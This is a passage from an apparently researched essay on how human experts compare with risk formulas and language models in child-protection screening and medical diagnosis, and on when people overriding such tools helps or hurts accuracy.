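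The Colorado simulation partly supports the critics. On its own, the tool would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did, with no sign that this would have reduced harm more. The workers' discretion seems to have protected these families from extra investigations.

Researchers also held discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, who said that such tools extend surveillance and that the money would do more good if given to families. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) replied that the concerns did not appear justified and that the groups had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. But that evidence doesn't address a parent's objection to extra scrutiny for having once asked the county for help.

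### The tool in 2026

Allegheny County still uses the tool. The county Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that staff use the score alongside their own experience and that it supports professional judgment without replacing it. The page describes the score as the likelihood of "harm within two years," although the model predicts removal from the home.

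The score has gained influence since the fault. Under the rules in force in 2024, the default is to investigate when the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household. The default is dismissal when the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. The county introduced the dismissal default in 2018, when it applied only to scores below 11 and children of 12 or older. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do, and investigators never see the score.

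These defaults make checking the inputs more important. In 2016 and 2017, screeners could still recommend an investigation when the score was wrongly low, and many did. A similar fault today could make dismissal the default, which a supervisor would have to override before anyone visited the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues also wondered whether screeners who had never worked without the tool would be as good at reading the records for themselves. After ten years, that question probably applies to much of the staff.

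## Doctors given a language model's diagnosis

Doctors had to decide how far to trust a computer's diagnosis more than forty years before Allegheny County's call screeners saw their first risk score. In 1971 a team led by F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, tested a diagnostic program on patients who arrived at the city's General Infirmary with sudden abdominal pain. The problem suited a computer because there were few likely diagnoses, and surgeons usually learned the correct one soon afterwards by operating. About half the patients had pain with no apparent cause, more than a quarter had appendicitis, and nearly all the rest had one of five other conditions.

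### The Leeds program

The program compared each new patient with records of earlier ones, using Bayes' theorem. It started from how common each condition was and then adjusted for the patient's symptoms and signs:

$$P(D \mid f_1,\dots,f_n) \;\propto\; P(D)\times P(f_1 \mid D)\times\dots\times P(f_n \mid D)$$

$P(D)$ is the share of patients who have condition $D$, and $P(f_1 \mid D)$ is the share of patients with that condition who show finding $f_1$. In the 1971 series, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had unexplained pain. Suppose that the pain moves to the lower right in 60% of appendicitis cases and 10% of unexplained ones, and that pressing and letting go hurts in 70% of appendicitis cases and 20% of unexplained ones. For a patient with both signs, multiplying the shares gives 0.28 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.118, for appendicitis and 0.49 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.010, for unexplained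 pain. Appendicitis is therefore about twelve times as likely. Multiplying assumes that, among patients with the same condition, having one sign doesn't make the other more likely. If it does, the program counts some evidence twice and its probabilities become too extreme, although it may still rank the right condition first.

The registrar, a mid-ranking surgeon, supplied the findings, so the program relied on a human observer just as Einhorn's formulas had relied on pathologists. De Dombal's team did not show the program's answers to the doctors treating the patients. Over eleven months the program correctly diagnosed 279 of 304 patients (91.8%). The registrars were right in 77.0% of their diagnoses, and the most senior doctor to see each patient was right 79.6% of the time. The senior doctors had an advantage over the program because they often examined the patient hours later, when the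 signs were clearer. They diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who had only unexplained pain, and the program did so in six.

De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported in a follow-up that patients also did better while the study was running. The share of inflamed appendixes that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, then rose back toward its old level after the trial closed in 1972. The researchers thought the doctors had benefited from constant feedback and the discipline of recording their findings for a computer.

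### The program in other hospitals

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) tried to separate these influences in a much larger study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*. It covered 16,737 patients at eight British centres and compared a period before the system arrived with one after. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. Part of the gain came from doctors leaving the diagnosis blank less often, in 2% of cases instead of 14%. The share of appendixes that burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

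At four of the centres, the researchers gave different groups of doctors different parts of the system. A printed form listing what to ask and examine raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7% on its own. Adding the computer raised it to 64.8%, so the form accounted for more than half of the total gain. The program itself was right in 68.2% of the cases it analyzed, slightly better than the doctors who had its help but far below its 91.8% in Leeds.

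Later reviewers were more skeptical. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) found that such tools gave fewer false alarms than unaided doctors but may have missed more real cases. Tools looked much more accurate in tests at the hospital that had developed them, and in tests run by their developers. In the only randomized trial that measured effects on patients, which covered 5,193 people, doctors with decision support admitted 34% to 39% of patients to hospital, against 43% for doctors without it. The trial found no clear difference in burst appendixes or unnecessary operations. The large improvements in the British before-and-after study may therefore have had other causes.

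Doctors mostly stopped using the program. Seven health districts in northwest England tried it in 1987, but only two still used it routinely after a year, according to Clyma and Lancaster's *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993). Sutton's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), the most hostile assessment, judged the computer less accurate than clinicians and advised hospitals to keep the forms and feedback instead of the computer. Nearly a third of the doctors who answered a survey for the 1986 study complained that the program took too long when they were busy.

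### Fifty physicians and a chatbot

Language models removed that obstacle, because a doctor can paste in a case as ordinary text. They can also be asked about any condition, not just seven causes of one complaint. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 50 American physicians in late 2023, 26 fully qualified and 24 still in specialist training. They randomly gave half access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, along with their usual reference works and search engines. The other half had only the usual resources.

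Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have seen them in training. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers out of 19 points without knowing who had written them, and only two of those points were for the final diagnosis.

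The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it. After adjustment, the difference was two percentage points, with a plausible range from −4 to 8. When the researchers themselves gave the cases to GPT-4, its median score was 92%.

This resembles the experiments in which psychologists saw the output of a formula for psychosis or brain damage, improved somewhat and still did worse than the formula. But those psychologists were given the formula's answer, whereas Goh's physicians had to get an answer out of a chatbot themselves. Of the 50 physicians, 29 had never used a chatbot or used one less than once a month, while the researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts. The trial therefore can't show whether the physicians rejected good advice or never received it. The model's 92% is also imprecise, since it rests on three attempts at each of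 six cases.

### Redesigned workflows and stronger models

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *From Tool to Teammate*, using the same scoring system and a customized GPT-4. Seventy physicians pasted the whole case into the model. Some saw its analysis before answering, and the others wrote their own answers first. The model then set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed. Physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the model's analysis and 82% after. Those who began with the model scored 85%. The model alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. Neither figure differed significantly from the physicians' scores with its help.

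The model had barely changed since Goh's trial, so the better workflow probably accounts for much of the improvement. When the doctor answered first, the researchers told the model to analyze the case independently before considering the doctor's answers. The transcripts suggested that the answers influenced it anyway, which would make its second opinion less useful.

A trial with a stronger model found a larger effect. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, about three quarters of them kidney specialists. The control group included the right diagnosis in its top three in 37.2% of cases. The other group, which could revise its answers after seeing GPT-5's suggestions, reached 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. In 178 cases the doctor's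 first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but after seeing GPT-5's suggestion the doctor corrected the answer in only 85 of them, about half.

Training may help doctors use language models. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which doctors took a course on using AI. Those given a language model then scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those without one. The trial doesn't show how much the course contributed, because this comparison measures the benefit of having the model.

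*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw a model's answer with the passages it cited from guidelines, textbooks or case reports, and could change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper doesn't directly report the accuracy of the model's answers shown to the physicians, but its counts imply that 644 of 736, or 87.5%, were right.

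| Study | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 90% | 47% |
| Everett and colleagues, model answers first | 75% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 88% | 71% |

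The scores measure different things, so only the last column can be compared between rows. It shows how much of the gap doctors closed between their unaided score and the model's score when they had the model's help. (With the lower figure of 87% for the model alone, Everett's shares would be 58% and 83%.) In the brain damage experiment of 1984, the interns closed a fifth of the gap and the experienced psychologists two thirds, so doctors with language models fall in about the same range.

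Doctors with a model did not beat the model alone in any of these studies. In Everett's study they came close enough that the difference could be chance, and in the others they did worse than the model. The dermatology counts show why. In 98 cases, the doctor's final diagnosis differed from the model's and one of the two was right. The doctor was right in only 31 of these, and overriding the model improves accuracy only if the doctor is right in more than half.

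### When the advice is wrong

The same counts show that bad advice made doctors less accurate. The dermatology model was wrong in 92 cases. Doctors had been right in 48 of them (52%) before they saw its answer, but in only 31 (34%) afterwards. When the model was right, their accuracy rose from 73% to 90%. Their accuracy improved overall because the model was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

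The cited passages made a large difference to whether doctors kept a correct answer when the model was wrong. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk, and it is one, but the doctors had reason to be swayed. In the 144 disagreements where either the doctor or the model was right and a citation seemed to support the model, the model was right 121 times, and the doctors ended with 101 correct answers. In the 75 such disagreements without a supportive citation, the model was right 50 times, and the doctors ended with 40 correct answers. Always accepting the model's answer would have given more correct answers in both situations, although it would also have meant accepting every wrong one.

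The citations may not have caused all of this. The doctors judged for themselves whether a passage supported the model, and someone already inclined to accept an answer may find its sources more convincing.

In the kidney trial, only one of 69 right answers became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. But the 69 seem to be all the right first answers in that group, including many for which GPT-5 was also right. The trial had too few wrong suggestions to test how well doctors resist them.

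Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had a better way to measure the influence of wrong advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Much of the apparent blind trust is therefore a mistake the doctor would have made anyway. The remaining gap of 17 points could be chance. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

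Some harmful advice gets past doctors in real clinics too. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations reached the final medical record.

### Real patients

The largest trial with real patients took place in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 clinics to keep records with or without a language model that commented automatically as they wrote. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

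The outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for the uneven spread of the two groups across clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model. The plausible range runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the model may have had no effect. Failure was so rare in both groups that there was little room for improvement. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

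The model did seem to improve the officers' decisions as recorded in their notes. The odds that reviewers found the diagnosis appropriate were about 70% higher when the officer had the model, as were the odds for the treatment plan. Reviewers also examined 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and rated 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. Reviewers considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 195 in which the officer followed the advice fully, they also included at least 521 of the 805 in which the officer departed from it. Officers may sometimes have had reasons they did not record, but most of these departures do not look like broken-leg exceptions.

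In a smaller trial, described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. One cardiologist assessed each patient with the help of AMIE, a medical system built by Google, and another did so without it. Heart specialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those done with AMIE and 24.3% of the others. AMIE sometimes invented findings, and in 6.5% of cases cardiologists reported that it had made a false statement that was probably clinically significant. When a cardiologist challenged one such statement, about abnormal heart muscle, AMIE withdrew it.

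Both trials show that a model can help clinicians with real patients, at least with their written decisions. Neither trial scored the model on its own, so they don't show whether clinicians using the model did better than the model alone.

### What a written case leaves out

A real patient with kidney disease arrives with several complaints, some irrelevant, and the doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. A case written for a trial already contains the results of those decisions, so part of the doctor's work is done before the model receives it. Bentegeac and colleagues acknowledge that their cases give selected information about a single diagnosis, and that real records are patchier and noisier. They also cite a review of 4,609 studies in which language models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the task was more realistic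 or the clinicians more experienced.

The objection doesn't make the trials unfair to doctors, who had the same selected facts as the models. The trials tested how well each side combined facts, which was Meehl's question, and the models usually did it better. Goh's team also removed some clues, for example by replacing the medical name of a characteristic rash with a description of how it looked. But a model that combines selected facts better than doctors may still be unsafe in charge of a patient.

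Chen and colleagues examined this by replaying 300 cases in stages. At each stage, AI systems had to choose tests and treatments using only what clinicians could have known by then. In one hospital's cases, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included a decision with moderate or severe potential for harm, most often because the system omitted something urgent or settled on a diagnosis too early. The figure combines strong and weak systems, and the audit did not test doctors' decisions in the same way, so it doesn't show whether doctors or the AI systems would have been safer.

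Correcting the systems was harder than spotting their mistakes. When the researchers only told a system to reconsider, it fixed 24.8% of its first errors. When they explained the problem and the right action, it fixed 73.6%, but in 30.2% of those continuations a new potentially unsafe element soon appeared. A doctor who supervises a model this way must already know the right answer and keep checking after giving it.

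The grading may also have favored the model. Most of the points in Goh's trial rewarded thorough written reasoning, and a model produces a full list of evidence in seconds, while a physician with an hour for six cases may leave out something obvious. This may explain some of the 16-point gap between the model and the unaided physicians. The graders didn't know who had written each answer, but they could still reward a thorough style. In the heart trial, too, specialists seem to have preferred the assisted assessments partly because they were more comprehensive.

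But style can't explain the whole pattern. The kidney trial counted only whether the right diagnosis was among three listed, and GPT-5 included it about twice as often as unaided doctors did. The dermatology questions were multiple choice, so writing style could not affect the scores, and the model did better than the doctors even after they had seen its answers.

The remaining objection is that a model may need a doctor to gather the facts. Chen and colleagues cite tests in which models became much less accurate when they had to question a patient instead of reading a finished case. The Leeds program also depended on doctors' findings. It could not diagnose two patients because the doctors could not agree on the findings, and it did worse in other hospitals, where the findings usually came from more junior staff.

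In the Spanish simulation, the assistant had only the information that the doctor's questions brought out. Doctors still included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it, compared with 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer. The doctors in the unassisted group could not look anything up, so the benefit would probably be smaller in an ordinary practice.

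Even if a model always needs a doctor to talk to the patient and examine them, that is a reason to keep the doctor as an observer. It doesn't follow that the doctor should make the final judgment from those observations, as with the pathologists in the Hodgkin's disease study. But the studies that scored a model alone could not test the value of information only the doctor has, because all the information in their cases was already written down.

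## What the cases share and where AI systems differ from the older formulas

The doctors who worked with language models judged written descriptions of patients, so they had no private information to add. In most of the earlier cases, people did have private information, but it helped them only occasionally.

| Decision | Person's private information | Feedback | Departures from the formula | Result |
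|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole in 1920s Illinois | Not recorded | Not recorded | None possible: the psychiatrists forecast separately | With a cutoff of ten points, the count matched or beat both psychiatrists |
| Neurosis or psychosis from a test profile | None | None at first, then up to 4,000 practice cases with answers | Some judges saw the rule's answer and could ignore it | Rule 70% right, average judge 62%; judges who saw the rule improved but stayed below it |
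| Severity of Hodgkin's disease | Anything on the slide beyond nine rated features | Not recorded | None possible: the pathologists rated separately | Overall ratings did not predict survival; formulas using the nine ratings did, weakly |
| Federal probation | Knowledge of the person beyond 15 scored factors | Arrests, which supervision may have changed | 10.6% of scores | Overrides made the risk levels less accurate |
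| Hiring for routine jobs | The manager's impressions | Nothing about most rejected applicants | 22% of the possible exceptions | Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner |
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | Details of the charge, officers' notes | Nothing about people they jailed | 18% of cases | About 90% of judges did worse than the score, about 10% better |
| Child-protection reports | The allegation and the full records | None about the families afterwards | Supervisors dismissed 39% of "mandatory" reports | Screeners often investigated despite wrongly low scores; in Colorado, teams with a score did at least as well as the tool's simulated best case |
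| Diagnosis with a language model | None in the written cases | None reported | At least 13% of answers in the dermatology study | Doctors improved but did not beat the model alone |

In seven of the eight cases, most people did no better than the formula, or did worse the more they departed from it. The exception is child protection, where the workers knew the allegation, which was not included in the score.

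Pathologists, probation officers and hiring managers all had private information and still did badly. The information that helped was relevant to the outcome and missing from the formula, such as the allegation or the extra facts that the better bail judges used well. But most of the probation officers' written reasons named things the score already counted.

How often people overrode a formula explains little about their accuracy. Federal officers overrode about one score in ten and still lost accuracy, while the better bail judges overrode as often as the worse ones. None of the people in the table got quick and complete feedback in their ordinary work, so these cases don't show how well experts do with it. Weather forecasters do get such feedback, and formulas that copied their judgments were no more accurate than the forecasters themselves.

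### What to expect from an AI aid

If AI aids behave like the older formulas, the tool alone will be hard to beat on questions that come up often, have few possible answers and have recorded outcomes. An expert who sees the tool's output will usually do better than before but worse than the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two laboratory experiments on predicting crime, both from 2019, that fit this pattern. In one, people who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than those who did not, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm. In the other, people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. An organization that compares its staff with and without the tool will therefore probably see an improvement, but it will miss the larger improvement from using the tool alone unless it measures that too.

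Free overrides should lower accuracy on average, and the problem should get worse as tools improve. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question and is right with probability $a$. A warning sign justifies an override only if

$$\frac{\text{share of the tool's wrong answers that show the sign}}{\text{share of its right answers that show the sign}} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

When there are two possible answers, overriding a tool whenever a particular sign appears improves accuracy only if the sign is more common among the tool's wrong answers than its right ones by a factor of more than 2.3 for a tool that is right 70% of the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Suppose a sign appears in half of a tool's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. Over 1,000 cases, a person who overrides the 70% tool whenever the sign appears corrects 150 errors and spoils 70 right answers. With the 90% tool, the same person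 corrects 50 errors and spoils 90 right answers. Someone who learned when to distrust a weak tool will therefore override a strong one too often, and will need a much higher threshold for overriding after each upgrade. The threshold is higher still when there are more than two possible answers, because the person must also pick the right alternative.

A minority of people will still add value because they have good private information and use it well, as about six of the 62 bail judges did, but they will be hard to identify from their results. People can check the inputs more dependably, since that only requires comparing them with the file.

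### Automated but not yet actuarial

All this assumes that AI aids resemble the formulas in the table. The bail and child-protection scores do, because their builders derived the weights from recorded outcomes. A language model instead learns from an enormous amount of text. Some of that text describes patients and what happened to them, but the model's answers to a given diagnostic question may never have been compared with what happened to the patients. Under the definitions that Dawes, Faust and Meehl gave in 1989, such a diagnosis is automated, like the output of their imaginary program that printed "dependency traits," but it is actuarial only if someone has checked it against outcomes.

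In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had language models read 189 interviews and estimate each person's score on a standard depression questionnaire, which that person had also filled in. A score of 10 or more counted as a positive screen. Lin built 880 automated raters by combining eleven open models with five ways of wording the request, two versions of the transcript, two ways of reading the answer and four ways of building the score.

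Many of the raters ranked people fairly well, with a median AUC of 0.75. But two raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, picked at random, gave opposite screening decisions for 40% of participants. Two models with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80 illustrate why. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom had positive screens, one model flagged 24 people and missed 14 of the 30, while the other flagged 80 and missed one. Both put people in roughly the right order, but one model's scores were generally higher than the other's.

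Lin then used 40 participants with known questionnaire scores to reset each rater's cutoff so that it flagged about the right share of people. Accuracy on the remaining participants rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. Only 30% of the participants had positive screens, so predicting "negative" for everyone would have been right about 70% of the time, better than the uncorrected raters and a little worse than the corrected ones.

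The models were all open, some of them were small, and the outcome was self-reported rather than diagnosed. A leading model might do better without any correction. Still, a clinic could not have told from the fluency of the answers which of the 880 raters it was using.

### Does the same case get the same answer?

Consistency was a large part of the older formulas' advantage. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, because most systems choose their words partly at random, so anyone relying on its consistency has to measure it.

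In recent tests, AI models were fairly consistent when asked the same question repeatedly. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) put about 1,270 questions to 13 models three times each. Depending on the model, all three answers matched on 92.3% to 100% of questions. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on harder questions. They asked each model ten times about each of 50 medical dilemmas in which either choice was reasonable, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas. The 25 physicians who answered the same questions were split in 24 of the dilemmas, with neither choice favored by more than 70% of them.

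The comparison favors the models because each physician answered only once. It shows that physicians disagree with one another, but not how often a physician would change their mind on a second reading. A fairer comparison would measure how often different models disagree, and Lin's results suggest that they can disagree a great deal. A hospital that adopts a single model gets consistent answers, much as it would if one doctor saw every patient, but the model's mistakes and values would also affect every patient. Chandak and colleagues make the same point about values.

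Small changes in the input affect a model's output more than rerunning the same input does, at least for weaker models. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested how slang, fillers and other surface noise affect models that choose between two answers. At a realistic level of noise, verdicts changed about 2% of the time for the most robust model and 12% for a Llama model. Lin's raters were more sensitive. Reversing the answer letters so that they ran from "nearly every day" to "not at all" shifted the share of people a model flagged by a median of 21 percentage points for the same interviews.

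Decisions also vary with the model version. Lin ran a compressed copy of one model on different software, with every other setting the same, and a median of 21% of its decisions changed. Moving from one Llama model to a larger and slightly older one changed 73%. A parole table goes out of date when the prisoners change, whereas a language model can give a new answer about the same person because its supplier has changed the model, and the user may not notice.

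Better models are not automatically steadier, either. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and found that two years of gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Part of their measure is a score for whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the score for that task is

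$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

A system that always succeeds scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that always fails. A system that succeeds in 80% of attempts scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency is useful only if the answers are good, and the Goldberg Rule's were good because Goldberg had chosen the rule by its results.

### Can the model see the broken leg?

Meehl's broken leg was a problem for formulas because somebody had to decide in advance which facts went into them. A language model reads whatever is in the file, so it can use a nurse's note that the patient is in a hip cast. Some information that only the clinician used to have is therefore now available to the model too.

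Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, tested a language-model agent that revised forecasts of daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route. A forecasting program first predicted sales from past sales alone and badly overestimated them during the Spring Festival, when demand on the route collapses. The agent could then look up holidays and earlier years and revise the forecast. During the nine days of the 2026 holiday, the program's forecasts were off by an average of 263% of actual sales, and the agent's revisions by 33%. Prophet, a standard forecasting method given the holiday dates, was off by 156%.

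A longer test, covering 126 days that included four holidays, shows where the agent revised the forecast. On the 106 days outside the holidays, its average error works out to about 205 in the data's rescaled units, compared with 204 for the unrevised forecast. So it changed almost nothing when it had no particular reason to, a restraint Meehl wanted from clinicians but seldom found. However, Prophet's error on those days was only about 153, so a better formula would have improved the forecasts there more than good exceptions to the existing one.

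The festival is not a true broken leg, because it comes every year and the agent mostly copied the previous year's pattern, so a formula could include it. The study also covers only one route, and its researchers work for the travel company Trip.com. In a follow-up on three ordinary weeks, the agent could consult notes on its earlier errors. With the notes, its error was slightly larger in one week (176 instead of 172) and clearly smaller in the next (60 instead of 93).

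Other tests also suggest that models can use context. In *The Forecast Critic* (2025), models that knew about planned promotions judged whether artificial sales forecasts were reasonable. The best score was 0.84, where 1 means finding every bad forecast with no false alarms. *Context is Key* (2024) found that language models beat numerical forecasting methods only when they had the relevant text.

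More text can also make predictions less accurate. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) gave models news articles before asking them to forecast events. The articles improved accuracy in some subjects and reduced it in others, where the models put too much weight on rumors or on the latest story. Interviewers who predict grades may have a similar weakness.

Recognizing that a fact calls for an exception is a separate skill. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), people would usually buy a bag of flour that cost one cent more than a friend's limit, but language models almost always refused. Newer models do better with recognized exceptions to professional rules. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested twelve models on 107 scenarios from medicine, law, finance and national security. One exception lets a doctor withhold information that would seriously harm the patient.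 The models' recommendations matched the professional rules 95.9% of the time, and when they erred on exceptions, they more often missed one than invented one.

Those exceptions appear in professional codes, and the scenarios stated the relevant facts plainly. A cast that a nurse mentions once on page 40 of a file is neither listed in a code nor stated plainly. The models could also react to facts that should not matter. Llama 3.1 70B recommended telling patients the truth in every case with serious consequences but in only about 9% of matching cases with minor consequences, although the duty was the same in both.

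Some researchers use a language model only to read. In *Paging Dr. GPT* (2025), a language model answers a set of clinical questions about each patient from the doctors' notes, and a standard prediction model, trained on what happened to earlier patients, combines the answers. The language model takes the place of Einhorn's pathologists, and a formula still combines the answers. The result is actuarial because recorded outcomes set the weights.

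### Reasons and hidden errors

A points score is the sum of the points for each factor, so a reader can see the reasons for the total, and correcting one of them changes it. A language model's explanation of its answer is more text from the same model, and correcting a mistake in that text might not change the answer.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi compared what models recommended with the reasons they gave. Nearly all the recommendations were appropriate, but only 46% of the responses cited the right professional rule. The rest mostly appealed to general principles or everyday morality. Three of the twelve models also graded the responses, and although they disagreed about how often the right rule appeared, the gap was large whichever one did the grading. A good answer can therefore come with a poor reason, but a wrong answer with a convincing reason is more dangerous. In the dermatology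 study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors usually gave up a correct diagnosis when a citation seemed to support the model's wrong one. Goldberg's rule produced only a classification, so it could not have misled anyone with a convincing reason.

People can also miss errors because nothing on the page points to them. The urgent omissions and premature diagnoses that Chen and colleagues found became more common later in a hospital stay. A doctor reading the plan sees sensible recommendations and has to think of the missing one unprompted. Scoring only the final diagnosis would not have revealed these errors, because the systems with the most accurate diagnoses did not always make the safest decisions along the way. Having a second model check the decisions only partly solves this, since the model that graded them disagreed with clinicians most about how harmful the decisions were.

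A common check is to reword the question and see whether the answer changes. Among Lin's raters, those that gave more consistent answers under rewording tended to be more accurate, so a changed answer is a reason for doubt. Consistency is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 2, a small open model, on 200 medical questions, each phrased in five different styles. On 77 of them, the model chose the same wrong answer all five times.

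### Stale rules, lost skill and lost discretion

Recht accepts Meehl's result but warns against applying it everywhere. His first concern is rules that stay in use after they stop working well. Technology companies call this staleness and constantly retrain their systems, which hospitals often don't do. Language models avoid part of the problem if they read current notes, but the correction that makes their answers actuarial can also go stale. When Lin applied the corrections from the first set of interviews to 86 new ones, which used automatic transcripts and a computer interviewer, one method overcorrected. The median share of people the raters flagged fell from 51% before correction to 23% after, when the true figure was 34%. Resetting cutoffs to match the expected share of positive screens worked better, giving 37%.

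Recht's second concern is that people who defer to a program all day lose expertise, because they get less practice and because following rules is dull enough to make them careless. He does not give a measurement of how much skill they lose. In a Virginia study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges' sentences followed a risk tool less closely over time, so reliance does not always grow. But judges who ignore a tool are weak evidence about doctors who use one for every patient. Lost skill can also make the tools less accurate, because many of them depend on people to supply the facts. If pathologists stop reading slides carefully, a formula that uses their ratings gets worse, and nobody is left who would notice the errors.

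Recht also objects that formulas take discretion away from people such as doctors and judges, who often consider benefits that averages don't capture. He thinks that making every decision fit a formula limits what we can do for people. When the Virginia judges used their discretion, they departed from the tool toward shorter sentences on grounds such as age, marital status and employment, but also toward longer sentences for Black defendants. Anyone who defends judges' discretion to be lenient on such grounds also has to find a way to limit the harsher treatment of Black defendants.

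Keeping a less accurate method also harms people, although the harm is harder to see. At the accuracy rates in the MMPI study, a hospital that relies on its average clinician instead of the rule will misdiagnose about 80 more patients in every 1,000, and a wrong diagnosis could lead to the wrong drug. Nobody can identify those 80 patients, but people can point to a patient whom a formula got wrong and a thoughtful doctor might have saved. In Virginia, a simulation suggested that if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, with slightly more reoffending. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile is a moral question, and judges who decline to follow the tool are also making a moral choice.

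The objection about discretion is strongest where people disagree about what the decision is for. It is weakest in cases like chest pain, where everyone wants the same outcome and only the prediction is in doubt, and most patients want the right diagnosis more than they want a doctor's personal one.

### Keeping score of your own overrides

Meehl ended his 1954 book with a clinician who says that this case is different, or that he feels surer this time. Meehl replied that "we have now to study the success frequency of the clinician's guesses" when the clinician feels that way. Anyone who works with an AI aid can use a spreadsheet to track how often their own guesses are right in such cases.

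The log needs to record the tool's answer, the person's answer, the reason for departing from the tool, and, later, the outcome. For a language model, it should also include the version and the wording of the prompt, because changing either makes it a different tool. The person should write the entry before the outcome is known, since hindsight makes a bad override look reasonable. Liao's agent works under similar rules. It can't erase the original forecast, and it must attach evidence and a degree of confidence to every revision. When the actual sales figures arrive, the system compares them with the original and revised forecasts.

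A person's reason for overriding the tool should be a fact that a colleague could check, such as "she stopped taking the drug on Tuesday," and not "this doesn't feel right." With a language model, the person can also add the fact to the file and ask again in a fresh session, without mentioning the answer they expect, because the model's answer may shift toward a doctor's opinion if the prompt includes it. If the answer changes, the tool was missing a fact. Otherwise, the person and the tool give the fact different weight, and people have usually been less accurate in disagreements of that kind.

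Suppose a clinic uses a tool that is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and its staff override it 200 times:

| Stated reason | Overrides | Person right | Tool right | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool had a wrong or missing fact | 30 | 24 | 6 | +18 |
| Something happened after the file was written | 20 | 13 | 7 | +6 |
| The tool gave a known fact too little weight | 90 | 33 | 57 | −24 |
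| General impression | 60 | 25 | 35 | −10 |
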